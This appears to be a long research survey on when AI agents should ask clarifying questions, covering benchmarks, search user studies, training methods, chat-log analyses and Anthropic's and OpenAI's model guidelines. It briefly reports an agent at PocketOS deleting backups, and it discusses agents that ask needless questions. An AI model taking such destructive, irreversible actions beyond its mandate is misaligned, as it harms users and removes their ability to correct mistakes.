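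These labels are rough because they rest on only three attempts. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time fails all three 34% of the time, so some details labeled "critical" aren't. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of the critical coding tasks at least once in three attempts without asking any questions.

Pu and colleagues gave five models a tool for questioning a simulated user who knew the deleted details. The prompt warned that the task might be missing critical information, so the models asked more often than they would in ordinary use. The table shows how often they asked and how many percentage points the tool added to the share of tasks they solved in at least one of three attempts.

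| Model | Tool use: asked | Gain | Office work: asked | Gain | Coding: asked | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 32.0 | 87% | 6.5 | 81% | 22.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 32.0 | 79% | 5.9 | 11% | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 31.0 | 48% | 7.1 | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 26.0 | 18% | 4.8 | 12% | 4.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 21.0 | 32% | 4.2 | 0% | −1.0 |

Gain per question is the gain divided by the total number of questions across all runs. On the tool-use tasks, GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points. Sonnet asked 186 questions in 300 runs, or 0.17 points per question. GPT-5.2 asked about 480, or 0.07 points per question, so its user would have answered more than twice as many questions for the same improvement. (Sonnet's 186 questions came from 167 runs, which is 56% of the total and doesn't fit the 73% in the table, so the shares are approximate.)

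This measure favours models that seldom ask. Gemini 3 Pro had the best figure, 0.24 on office work, but its total gain there was the second smallest. Ask-F1, the score used in HiL-Bench, avoids this by also penalising agents for gaps they never ask about.

Most of the benefit of asking came from the critical tasks. On tool use, Opus 4.5 rose from 14% to 70% on critical tasks but only from 73% to 77% on divergent ones. GPT-5.2 fell from 95% to 85% on benign tasks when it could ask, though there were only 20 such tasks, so the drop represents two tasks.

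GPT-5.2's 22-point gain in coding may be overstated. Without asking, it solved none of the 31 critical tasks and all of the other 69, as would be expected if the tasks had been labeled by whether its own attempts succeeded. The critical group would then include tasks it failed through bad luck, some of which it might have solved on another try without asking.

A judge model flagged excessive questioning in 38% of the GPT-5.2 runs that included questions, compared with 8% for Gemini 3 Flash. It also flagged problems with question quality in 97% of these GPT-5.2 runs, most often for bundling several questions together. A busy user might prefer bundled questions, though, because three questions in one message interrupt her only once.

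### Telling the agent who is waiting

Pu and colleagues also tested whether Sonnet 4.5 would ask less if questions seemed more burdensome. They added a short description of the user to its instructions and reran the tool-use tasks. Gains here are in partial progress, the share of a task's checkpoints that the agent passed.

| Description of the user | Questions in 300 runs | Gain in points | Gain per question |
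|---|---|---|---|
| None | 186 | 23.3 | 0.13 |
| A supervisor, waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 | 0.10 |
| Working on other things, but available | 241 | 23.8 | 0.10 |
| A busy executive | 124 | 16.7 | 0.13 |

Returns fall faster than the averages show. The supervisor answered 142 more questions than the executive for 8.9 more points, or 0.06 points per extra question, less than half the average gain per question from the executive's 124. Whether the extra questions are worthwhile depends on how much a point of progress is worth compared with a minute of the user's time, which the experiment does not establish.

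How often Sonnet asked also depended partly on what information was missing. It asked 0.99 questions per run on critical tasks with the supervisor and 0.22 on benign tasks with the executive. But the supervisor's description ended with "Do not guess", and the executive's told the agent to interrupt only to prevent a factual failure and otherwise to make reasonable assumptions. The experiment therefore shows that Sonnet followed instructions about asking, but gives less evidence about whether it can judge for itself how much a busy person's time is worth.

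Models have more trouble when the cost is a bare number. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, scored replies to factual questions as

accuracy − α × number of questions − β × number of words in the answer

with accuracy out of 100, and told the model the values of α and β. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked a question 24% of the time when questions were free and 50% of the time when each cost 20 points, the reverse of what it should have done. Gemini 3 Flash moved in the right direction, from 34% to 22%. A much smaller model that the researchers had trained on such prices went from 55% to 18%.

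### Good and bad questions in web search

Simulated users never get annoyed, so evidence about annoyance has to come from people. Much of it is from web search, where engines have asked clarifying questions for years. *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (2020) draws on 74.6 million occasions when Bing showed a question above the search results, with up to five answers to click. Users were more likely to respond to more specific questions. As *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022) points out, people can skip such a question and go straight to the results. A spoken assistant, or an agent that stops work to ask, has no results page to fall back on, so it has to decide each time whether to ask or answer.

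*Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2023) found that good questions improved both search performance and satisfaction, while poor and even middling ones did harm, so people might have been better off with none. A follow-up, *Asking Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Sun and colleagues), studied whole search sessions in which 89 participants researched topics such as a holiday in Bellevue, Washington. For that topic, a good question was "Which Bellevue are you interested in?" and a poor one asked about a hospital called Bellevue in New York.

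| Questions shown | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | Correct results saved | Session length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.33 | 1.86 | 67 s |
| Only poor ones | 3.00 | 2.17 | 69 s |
| Only middling ones | 3.63 | 1.58 | 56 s |
| Only good ones | 3.65 | 2.96 | 90 s |

When every search came with a question, regardless of the question's quality, sessions averaged 102 to 109 seconds and satisfaction was between 3.17 and 3.32. Good questions seem to have been worth the time they took, but only when the system left out the others. Satisfaction ratings varied widely between people, and the study doesn't mark any of these differences as statistically significant. Middling questions also scored well on satisfaction, unlike in the earlier study, although people who saw them saved the fewest correct results.

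People who saw a good question after a poor one spent 18 seconds on the results page and saved 0.77 results, compared with 31 seconds and 1.48 results when both questions were good. The poor question may have made them lose trust and take the next one less seriously. But a good first question also leads to a better search query, which could explain some of the difference.

People will answer more questions than designers might expect. *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020) tested a system that asked questions to find a product, and people answered 11 to 21 of them on average. Some then gave up because they were tired or the questions were irrelevant. About 12% to 17% of the answers contradicted the description of the product the person was looking for. Under the earlier rule for misleading replies, an error rate of 15% makes a question worthless once the model is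 85% sure.

### Satisfied users check less

Current assistants write a whole recommendation after asking, and the user then has to judge it. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how clarifying questions affect that judgment. In the study, 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip to New York. Half answered two clarifying questions before each recommendation, and the other half got the recommendation straight away. Each participant saw three recommendations, two of which each broke a stated requirement. For example, one faulty recommendation was for a lock that the user could install herself, as she wanted, but it would arrive in two weeks when she needed it installed within one.

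| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing the answer | 81 s | 55 s |
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Satisfaction (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt a need to double-check (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

General trust in the assistant did not differ significantly. Among people who had answered questions, 60% accepted the faulty answer when the mistake was in a part of the task the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it was elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question makes that part of the task feel settled. The assistant had learned who would install the lock but nothing new about the deadline.

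Some of the extra acceptance is an intended effect of clarifying questions. The answers fitted people's preferences better, and requests for changes based on taste fell from 19% of cases to 11%. The evidence that people overlooked more mistakes is weaker. They pointed out the planted mistake in 30% of the faulty answers, compared with 38% without questions, but the difference wasn't significant. The participants also had nothing at stake, since they weren't going to buy the lock.

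Participants didn't find the questions tiresome, rating the extra effort at 2.8 out of 7. But they looked least carefully at the parts of the answer they had been asked about, which a developer who only surveyed users about annoyance would miss. One remedy Zheng and colleagues propose is for the system to recheck those parts. Each person answered only six questions, so the experiment can't show whether replies become careless with repetition, for example by the twenty-first request to delete logs.

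### What an agent can do instead of asking

An agent can avoid interrupting the user by stating its assumption and carrying on. A note such as "I took 'old' to mean over 90 days" is quick to read, and it is better than a question when the assumption is probably right and the user can easily change the result. But it only works if the user reads it. Even when they were asked no questions, participants in Zheng and colleagues' study later reported noticing only half of the planted mistakes, although the requirements had been on the screen beside the answer. The assumption therefore belongs at the top of the reply. After a permanent deletion, the user can learn from the note what was lost but can't recover it.

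Answering several readings at once works well when each answer is short. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, give the example "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", where the budget may apply to both genres or only to thrillers. Their method returns a labelled database query for each reading, and the user picks one. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters by rewarding it for covering every valid answer to ambiguous questions and penalising extra answers to clear ones. It found all the valid readings for 74% of ambiguous database questions. A model almost sixty times larger, given only a prompt, did so for 18%.

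People would often have had to sort through readings nobody intended, because only 41% of the small model's answers to clear questions about a passage of text were correct. On clear database questions, 75% were correct. Saparina and Lapata limit their lists to five readings and suggest that a clarifying question may suit requests with more.

Berant and colleagues' penalties, α for a question and β for each extra word, can help a model choose between listing the possible answers and asking a question. If both would improve accuracy equally, the list is better when β × the number of extra words is less than α. Suppose α is 20 points and a list adds 60 words. If β is 0.1, the list's penalty is 6 points, so the model should list the answers, but if β is 0.7, the penalty is 42 points, so the model should ask. β is higher when someone is driving or using a small screen. A list also works only if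 the answers can coexist. An agent can prepare two database queries, but it can't both delete the logs and keep them.

A draft or plan is better than a question when the user would recognise what she wants but couldn't describe it. It can also show many assumptions at once, which is less tedious than asking about each. Some coding products have a mode in which the agent proposes a plan before changing anything. For the old logs, the plan could be a list of what the agent is about to delete, grouped by type. The user may spot "access records", which she would never have thought to mention. But she has to read the plan, and her reply may not help much, since people in Tang and colleagues' planning study often rejected a plan without saying how to fix it. A full draft also wastes more work than an outline if the agent has misunderstood the goal.

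The agent can also start with steps that are easy to undo, such as moving the logs to a holding folder for 30 days. This is better than asking when someone will notice a mistake while the agent or the user can still reverse it. However, moving the logs doesn't free any disk space during that time, which may have been the reason for the request. The agent also must not be able to delete the spare copy, as the agent at PocketOS did when it deleted the backups. The waiting period has to be long enough for someone to notice the mistake. An engineer who needs a debugging log will probably notice it's missing within days, but missing access records may go unnoticed until an audit a year later.

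## Can models be taught to ask better questions?

Researchers have tried to improve models' questions with prompts and, since 2024, with training. The training methods differ mainly in how they measure a question's quality.

### Prompts and added structure

Telling a model to ask clarifying questions makes it ask more, but often about requests that are already clear. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, tested Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, on questions about company accounts. Of these questions, 16% were ambiguous. When the prompt let the model choose between asking and answering, it asked for clarification on 33% of the ambiguous questions and 41% of the clear ones. When the prompt made it ask every time, its answers were worse than when it never asked.

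*ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) uses a program to check whether the model should ask a question. For example, the request "Write a function to sort a list of elements" leaves open whether the order should be ascending or descending. The model writes a few test inputs, and a program varies them to make many more. The model then writes several solutions, and the program runs each one on all the inputs. If the outputs agree, ClarifyGPT returns one of the solutions without asking anything. If some solutions sort in ascending order and others in descending order, it shows the model one of each, and the model identifies the ambiguity in the request and writes questions about it. ClarifyGPT adds the answers to the request, and the model writes the final code.

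ClarifyGPT had GPT-4 ask clarifying questions about 140 of 427 short Python problems, with an average of 2.85 questions each, and ten people answered them. The share of problems solved rose from 71.0% to 80.8%, compared with 73.8% for GPT-Engineer, an open-source tool that asks about every request.

The people answering ClarifyGPT's questions could see the tests used to check the code, including the expected outputs, so they could settle details that a real user might never have considered. Like other methods based on disagreement, ClarifyGPT also asks nothing if the model makes the same wrong assumption every time, and it asks needlessly if the solutions differ only because some have bugs.

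### Learning from the best conversations

Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, had a model learn from its own most successful questions. They used GPT-4 to invent 110 personas, such as June, who runs a small bistro in Brooklyn, and combined them with 550 everyday requests, such as one for a good book to read. GPT-4 saw both the persona and the request and wrote an ideal answer. The model in training, Mistral 7B, saw only the request. Each round of training went as follows:

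1. The model holds ten conversations about each request, of up to three turns each, with another model playing the persona.
2. A program checks how probable the original Mistral model finds the ideal answer after each conversation, and keeps the conversation that makes it most probable.
3. The model writes its own answer at the end of that conversation.
4. The researchers retrain the original model on the questions and answers from the conversations they kept.

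Suppose the ideal book for a user named June is a chef's memoir. That answer is more probable after a conversation in which she mentions her bistro than after one about her cat, so the questions that led her to mention the bistro are kept.

After two rounds of training, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 72% of requests. Much of this gain seems to come from the trained model making better use of the replies to its questions. When the original model wrote answers based on the trained model's conversations, it won at most 57% of the comparisons, and only 50% after a third round.

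Without the third step, the model lost the ability to answer and kept asking questions. When Andukuri and colleagues trained it on GPT-4's ideal answers instead, it made up facts about the user, because those answers used details that hadn't come up in the conversation.

STaR-GATE teaches a model what to ask but not when to ask, since GPT-4 tailored every ideal answer to a persona. It also rewards some questions that would be odd in practice. One persona, Zara, is an astrophysicist who sails to relax and receives letters from a stranger. GPT-4's ideal advice on her job interview mentions the sailing and the letters, so questions about her hobbies would score well, though few people who want interview tips would see the point of them.

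### Judging a question by what follows

Raters who see only a clarifying question can't tell what it will lead to, so Zhang, Knox and Choi score each question by the answer the model gives after the user replies. For each request, their model proposes six clarifying questions and one direct answer. They simulate one user for each answer that annotators had accepted, and that user replies to the questions as someone expecting that answer would. A question's score is the share of users who then get the answer they expected. A direct answer's score is the share of users who expected that answer, and ties go to the direct answer. They then train the model on pairs of higher- and lower-scoring responses using DPO, the preference method introduced earlier.

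Two users ask when the first Harry Potter film came out, one meaning the premiere and the other the general release. Answering "16 November" is right for only one of them and scores ½. Asking "The premiere or the general release?" scores 1 if the model knows both dates. If it doesn't know the premiere date, asking also scores only ½, so the method selects the direct answer. The method therefore favours questions whose replies the model can use.

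Training improved the questions more than the decisions about when to ask them. After training, a Llama 2 model that could either ask or answer matched annotators' labels of "ambiguous" and "clear" 53.7% of the time. Asking equally often but at random would have matched them 52.1% of the time. The trained model's answers scored 24.3 out of 100, compared with 23.4 for the random version.

Models trained to ask every time improved about as much on clear questions (12 to 15 points) as on ambiguous ones (11 to 13). Zhang, Knox and Choi conclude that clarifying questions can help a model find the right answer even when nothing is ambiguous. But the simulated user's replies may also have contained hints. The model playing the user was given the expected answer, and although the researchers excluded replies that contained it, a reply can narrow down the possibilities without stating the answer.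 Someone with a real question doesn't know the answer and couldn't give such hints.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, look further ahead. To score a possible reply, they let the model and a simulated user continue the conversation for a few turns, and then calculate

reward = task success + engagement − min(λ × length, 1)

A language model rates engagement from 0 to 1, and λ sets the penalty for making the user read and write more. The reply's score is the average over several simulated continuations.

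In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained model's function also converts everything to lower case and removes punctuation and common words, which the user didn't want. The trained model first asks about such choices. A judge that saw only the first reply preferred the untrained model's version because it looked more complete, but the question scored much higher when the scoring was based on continuations of the conversation.

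The gains on simulated tasks were small in absolute terms. In coding, the pass rate of Llama 3.1 8B was 9.3% without training, 11.0% with a prompt that encouraged questions, and 13.0% after training. Wu and colleagues also had 201 people write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with one of these three versions. People who used the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied than those who used the untrained one and took 10.4% less time. People took longest with the prompted version, and one participant complained that it asked the same questions "over and over".

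This study is the best evidence so far that training can produce questions people find useful. But almost any sensible question about the writer helps with a personal statement, so the study provides little evidence about whether the model can recognize when no question is needed.

### Learning from labelled conversations

*Learning to Clarify* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) starts from recorded conversations in which each assistant turn is labeled as a clarifying question or an answer. Its method, action-based contrastive self-training, pairs each recorded turn with a bad example of the opposite kind, written by Google's Gemini Ultra. If the assistant asked which year the user meant, in the bad example it guesses a year.

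During training, the model also writes its own reply to each turn. If it answers where the recorded assistant asked a question, or asks where the assistant answered, its reply becomes the new bad example. If it makes the same choice as the assistant, a simulated user continues the conversation until the model gives an answer. If that answer is close enough to the correct one, the whole exchange becomes the new good example; otherwise, it becomes the bad one. DPO then trains the model to prefer the good example.

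One training method includes a step that simulates the rest of the conversation. Trained this way on only 50 conversations about financial tables, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 82 out of 100 on choosing between asking and answering, compared with 69 after ordinary supervised training on the same conversations. With 250 conversations, the scores were 90 and 87, so the method helps most when examples are scarce. The simulation mainly helped the model use the replies to its questions. Without it, the model's score for answers after a question fell from 57 to 50.

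How well models learned when to ask varied greatly between tasks. On database requests that Chen and colleagues had made ambiguous, even supervised training led models to choose correctly between asking and answering 99.8% of the time. On questions about short passages, their method scored 53 after training on 250 conversations, compared with about 47 for a model that always answered. High scores on artificially ambiguous requests are therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to notice ambiguity elsewhere.

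The model also learns the annotators' mistakes from the labels. If people asked needless questions in the recorded conversations, it learns to ask them too. The final version of *Learning to Clarify* reports that the method also works without labels for asking and answering.

### Rewarding the question itself

Running an agent to the end of a long software task for every question in training would take too much computing power. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) instead measured in advance which missing facts mattered. They removed different kinds of information from bug reports and ran a coding agent on 700 of the edited reports. They then estimated how much each kind contributed to success using Shapley values, a method of dividing credit among factors that act together. Error messages and descriptions of the failure had the highest estimates, followed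 by details of how to implement the fix, but the estimates were too uncertain for a firm ranking.

They used these estimates to train CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter model that reads a bug report and writes all its questions before the coding agent starts. A judge model gives each set of questions four scores between 0 and 1:

| Score | What raises it |
|---|---|
| Non-redundancy | Few questions ask for something already in the report |
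| Diversity | Few questions resemble each other or those written for other reports |
| Answerability | The complete report contains the answers |
| Relevance | The questions concern the kinds of information that matter most |

The reward is the average of the four scores. If one of four questions is redundant (0.75), none are alike (1), two are answerable (0.5) and relevance is 0.6, the reward is about 0.71. The judge applies the scores in order, and a set of questions that does too badly on any one of them gets no reward. This prevents the model from raising its answerability score by asking about facts already in the report.

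Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested CLARITI on 250 incomplete bug reports, with GPT-5 playing the user.

| Source of questions | Tasks solved | Questions per task | Answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 | – |
| CLARITI, supervised training only | 24.2% | 1.5 | 38% |
| CLARITI without the answerability score | 24.4% | 2.5 | 34% |
| CLARITI without the relevance score | 32.0% | 2.2 | 39% |
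| CLARITI, all four scores | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 37% |
| None needed (complete report) | 41.6% | 0 | – |

CLARITI beat GPT-5 by only three tasks, so the two did about equally well, but CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions. It asked about the failure itself in 26% of its questions, compared with 10% for GPT-5.

It is less clear why the answerability score helped so much. Removing it lowered the share of answerable questions by only 3 points but the share of tasks solved by 12 points. Vijayvargiya and colleagues attribute the drop in solved tasks to unanswerable questions cluttering the agent's instructions. But GPT-5 asked roughly three unanswerable questions per task, about twice as many as the version without the answerability score, and still solved far more tasks.

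Li, Wu and Meng's method, CIGAsk (September 2026), has separate rewards for what the model asks and when it asks. The first measures how much the user's reply helps an unchanging copy of the model predict the right answer:

reward for a question = 0.3 × [ln P(right answer, with the reply) − ln P(right answer, without it)]

If the reply raises that probability from 20% to 60%, the reward is 0.3 × ln 3, or about 0.33. The method caps this reward so that one lucky reply can't dominate. A fixed copy of the model measures the probability, so the measure doesn't shift during training.

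The second reward depends on a label that marks the request as ambiguous or clear.

| | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear request | −0.3 | 0 |

If a request has probability p of being ambiguous, the average reward is 0.3p − 0.3(1 − p) for asking and −0.3p for not asking. On this reward alone, asking is better whenever p is above one third.

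CIGAsk also rewards the final answer. On the questions about company accounts, the trained Qwen2.5 7B asked for clarification on 87% of the ambiguous questions and 26% of the clear ones. After supervised training alone, it had never asked. Its answer score also rose from 0.58 to 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Do models learn when to ask, or only to ask more?

STaR-GATE and the training experiment on HiL-Bench gave the model no clear requests, so they couldn't teach it when not to ask. CollabLLM (Wu and colleagues) and CIGAsk (Li, Wu and Meng) provide better evidence because they report how often their models asked questions about both clear and ambiguous requests. The last column below, calculated from those rates, shows what share of the model's questions would be needless if one request in five were ambiguous.

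| Model | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | Needless questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, prompted to choose | 33% | 41% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, after CIGAsk | 87% | 26% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 16% | 10% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after CollabLLM | 53% | 28% | 68% |

Both methods made the model better at telling ambiguous requests from clear ones. But clear requests are more common, so asking about even a moderate share of them produces many needless questions. A user of the CollabLLM model would get more than three times as many useful questions as before, and nearly three times as many needless ones.

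*When to Ask, When to Answer* (November 2026) trains a model only to decide whether to ask a question or answer. The model must identify which object in a shop a customer means. It gains 1 point for a right answer, and loses 1 for a wrong answer and 0.1 for each question. If the customer could mean either of two jackets, guessing scores 0 on average, while asking a question that separates them and then answering correctly scores 0.9. If only one jacket is possible, answering immediately scores 1.

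At each turn, a language model writes one possible question and one possible answer. A small added component, the chooser, estimates how many points each will lead to and picks the better one. The language model doesn't change during this training, so the chooser can learn to stop asking without making the questions worse. The chooser picked the ideal number of questions more consistently than two reinforcement learning methods that started from the same model. But the game lists every object the customer could mean, while a model answering an ordinary request has to work out the possible meanings itself.

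### Does the skill carry over?

CollabLLM's results in the table test transfer, because Wu and colleagues trained the model on coding and tested it on questions about short passages. Some of what it learned carried over, but so did a greater tendency to ask unnecessary questions. Training on HiL-Bench also carried over between software and database tasks. Li, Wu and Meng say that CIGAsk transfers across datasets, meaning that the same training procedure works on each one. Because they retrained the model every time, their results don't show that a model trained on company accounts would ask good questions about anything else. CLARITI's test bug reports came from different software projects than its training data, which is a smaller change than moving to a new kind of task.

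It is harder to establish whether the skill carries over from simulated users to people. STaR-GATE gives some reason for concern, because the trained model's 72% win rate fell to 65% when a different model played the persona, and to at most 62% with another. Both replacements may have been worse at the role, but the trained model might also have learned questions that suited the simulated user it trained with. Andukuri and colleagues suggest training with several simulated users. Zhang, Knox and Choi used one simulated user for training and another for testing, so that their model couldn't succeed just by learning the habits of the first.

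In most of these experiments, the simulated user has the full request or the right answer, so training can reward questions that a real person couldn't answer. Switching to another simulated user with the same information doesn't fix this. CLARITI's answerability score limits questions to those the complete bug report can answer, but the person who wrote a short report may not know everything in the complete one.

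The two studies with people are more encouraging. ClarifyGPT did slightly better with people's answers than with simulated ones (80.8% compared with 78.7%), but the simulated user had also seen the tests. In CollabLLM's study, people had no answer key and still preferred the trained model, but they were writing about topics they had chosen, so they could answer most questions from their own ideas and experience.

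## What do deployed assistants do, and what are they told to do?

Most of the results so far come from tests in which researchers wrote the requests and decided whether anyone would answer the model's questions. Records of everyday use show what assistants do with requests from real users. Anthropic and OpenAI also publish how they want their models to handle unclear requests.

### Questions in chat logs

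In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) studied English conversations from three collections. WildChat contains conversations that people had with several OpenAI models and shared in exchange for free access. The Bing Chat collection contains conversations with Microsoft's chat assistant, which also ran on OpenAI models. In MultiWOZ, one person played a customer with a task such as booking a hotel, and another played the assistant.

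GPT-4o mini labelled the turns in these conversations, separating clarifications ("Do you want a story or plan to write one too?") from follow-ups ("Can you make it longer?") much as *Grounding Gaps* does. To check the labels, three of the researchers labelled ten conversations from each collection themselves. At first they often disagreed about which questions were clarifications and which were follow-ups, and the model's labels scored 0.75 out of 1 against their final ones, so rates of a few per cent are rough.

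In the two chat collections, models clarified in 2% of their turns, about as often as the human assistants in MultiWOZ. Shaikh and colleagues report that people were three times as likely to clarify as models, but the people in that comparison were the users asking for help, who clarified in 6% of their turns. MultiWOZ customers clarified in 3% of theirs. The models may still have asked too little, because MultiWOZ customers had a set task and probably left fewer gaps than people typing their own requests.

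The models differed more clearly from human assistants in how much they wrote. They gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants. A long reply sometimes covers what the user meant, but the user has to find it. Users of the chat assistants also reworded their requests in 5% of turns and corrected the assistant in 18%, compared with 4% and 3% in MultiWOZ. The paper may have swapped the 5% and 18%, because it later reports that 10.7% of WildChat sessions began with another attempt at a request from the previous half hour, and describes that figure as higher than the rate of corrections.

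Trouble early in a conversation tended to continue. In WildChat, 12% of first turns contained a sign of trouble, such as a correction or a reworded request. After a turn with such a sign, the chance of another in the next turn was 30%. In Bing Chat the figures were 8% and 32%. These figures are weak evidence for Shaikh and colleagues' view that failures compound, which would make an early clarifying question more valuable. An opening message has no reply to correct, so its rate is bound to be low, and a fairer comparison would be with second turns that followed a good start. Signs of progress also persisted, rising from 32% to 47% in WildChat, as we would expect if some conversations are easier than others.

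Shaikh and colleagues then built RIFTS, a test of 1,740 opening messages from WildChat. They trained a small model to predict from a user's message alone whether the user would next clarify something, ask for more, or do neither. The model did only somewhat better than chance, so the test uses only messages it classified confidently and correctly. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, responded as the test required 23% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. They were right on 96% of the messages that needed no question and 2% of the rest.

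Some of the clarifying questions the test requires are doubtful. A model fails if it answers "What causes tailbone pain?" by listing common causes instead of first asking for clarification. In another message, the user asks for a prediction of a football match, which is difficult mainly because the model lacks current information. When the researchers used the predictor to tell Llama 3.1 8B when to ask, its score rose to 54%, but the same kind of predictor had chosen the test messages.

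### How often Claude Code asks

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on about 500,000 more recent interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which can change files. Claude's questions and people's interruptions both became more common as tasks grew more complex, but the questions increased faster. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it.

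The "more than twice" figure also appears in a different comparison. A summary posted in an online community of CFA UK, a society for investment professionals, says that on the most complex tasks Claude asks more than twice as often as people interrupt it. In presenting the results, Anthropic says only that Claude asked more often than people interrupted, and gives no ratio. The CFA UK post otherwise repeats Anthropic's wording closely, so both versions may come from the company.

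Anthropic takes the increase as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that the questions may be needless or badly timed. Product features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude proposes a plan before it changes anything, may also affect the rate. Complex tasks also have more gaps to ask about. If the hardest tasks had five times as many gaps as the simplest, an agent that asked twice as often on the hardest tasks would ask about a smaller share of the gaps.

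A separate sample of 500,000 completed turns shows why Claude stopped. The examples in the table are invented.

| Reason for stopping | Share | What it might look like with "delete the old logs" |
|---|---|---|
| Offer a choice of approaches | 35% | "Delete them, or move them to an archive?" |
| Gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | "How much free space does the server report now?" |
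| Clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | "How old is old?" |
| Request credentials or access | 12% | "I need permission to open the log folder." |
| Get approval before acting | 11% | "Delete these 40 files?" |

Only 13% of the stops were to clarify a vague request. The share rises to 46% if questions that obtain something the agent lacks also count as clarifying. The largest group, in which the agent offers the user a choice, is harder to classify. Choosing between deleting and archiving settles what the user meant, but choosing between two ways of writing the same program may not.

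When people interrupted Claude, they did so 32% of the time to supply missing technical context or a correction. People with around ten sessions' experience interrupted in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. These figures suggest that people interrupted with context or a correction in roughly 2% to 3% of turns. Claude probably should have asked about some of those gaps, but others may have been ordinary programming mistakes. The estimate also leaves out people who waited until Claude had finished before correcting it, so Claude didn't necessarily catch more gaps than people did, even though its questions outnumbered their interruptions.

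Claude itself made these classifications. Anthropic checked them against internal data where it could, but for privacy reasons its researchers couldn't read the underlying sessions. The study covers only one company's product, used mostly for software work, in late 2025 and early 2026.

### What the makers ask for

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, describes how the company wants Claude to behave and is used in its training. It says Claude should look for the most plausible interpretation of a request, neither too literal nor too liberal. Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, while someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its content changed. Claude should ask for clarification "in cases of genuine ambiguity", but the document also lists asking more than necessary on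 simple agentic tasks as a fault, along with needless refusals and excessive warnings.

The constitution sets no threshold for when to ask, which fits its general preference for judgment over fixed rules. But Askell and Carlsmith accept that rules make more sense when mistakes are severe enough that predictability becomes critical. That reasoning could justify a fixed rule to confirm before any permanent deletion, even if it led to some unnecessary questions.

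Sometimes the person who wrote an unclear instruction isn't there to ask. Operators, Anthropic's term for businesses that build products on Claude, usually give Claude standing instructions and then leave it to talk to their customers. Suppose an operator tells Claude to use only formal English, and a customer writes in French. The operator may have cared about formality and forgotten about other languages, or may have wanted English whatever language the customer used. Anthropic tells Claude to assume that the operator isn't following the conversation. If the rest of the instructions don't settle the matter, Claude might reply formally in both languages, which covers both readings without asking a question.

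OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, had an entry headed "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" in the version discussed in Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The entry was a guideline, meaning a default that could give way to what users or developers wanted. In a later version, OpenAI (2025) tells the assistant to work out which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask where appropriate. This is meant to prevent mistakes such as deleting all the files when told to "clean up my desktop".

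This advice links questions to particular actions, which suits long tasks. An agent cleaning up a desktop could sort files into folders without asking, and stop to ask only before deleting any. It still needs to recognise that deleting them depends on an assumption.

OpenAI replaced that version in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models taking more consequential actions must understand people's intentions well enough to use good judgment where their instructions don't cover the situation. A new subsection, described in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), covers how past conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's view of what people want. A model that remembers which server the user retired doesn't need to ask about it, but an outdated memory may make the model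 more confident in a wrong guess.

Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and in practice, so the earlier advice about questions probably still describes what OpenAI wants.

Models don't always meet the aims set out in these documents. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge this about Claude, and Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, quotes a similar warning from OpenAI. In OpenAI's own tests, overall compliance with the Model Spec was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. These figures cover every kind of behaviour, including tone and personality, so a model could score well and still ask too few clarifying questions. In the tests by Dutta and colleagues described earlier, GPT-5.4 usually answered ambiguous questions straight away.

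### Questions built into products

A product can make an agent stop and check with the user whether or not the model notices that a request is unclear. By default, Claude Code needs the user's approval for each action. But approving an action is a different decision from answering a clarifying question. If a user asks an agent to delete some logs and it replies "May I run this command?", she has to work out which logs the command would delete and whether those are the ones she meant. A question such as "Debugging logs or access records?" tells her the two possible meanings.

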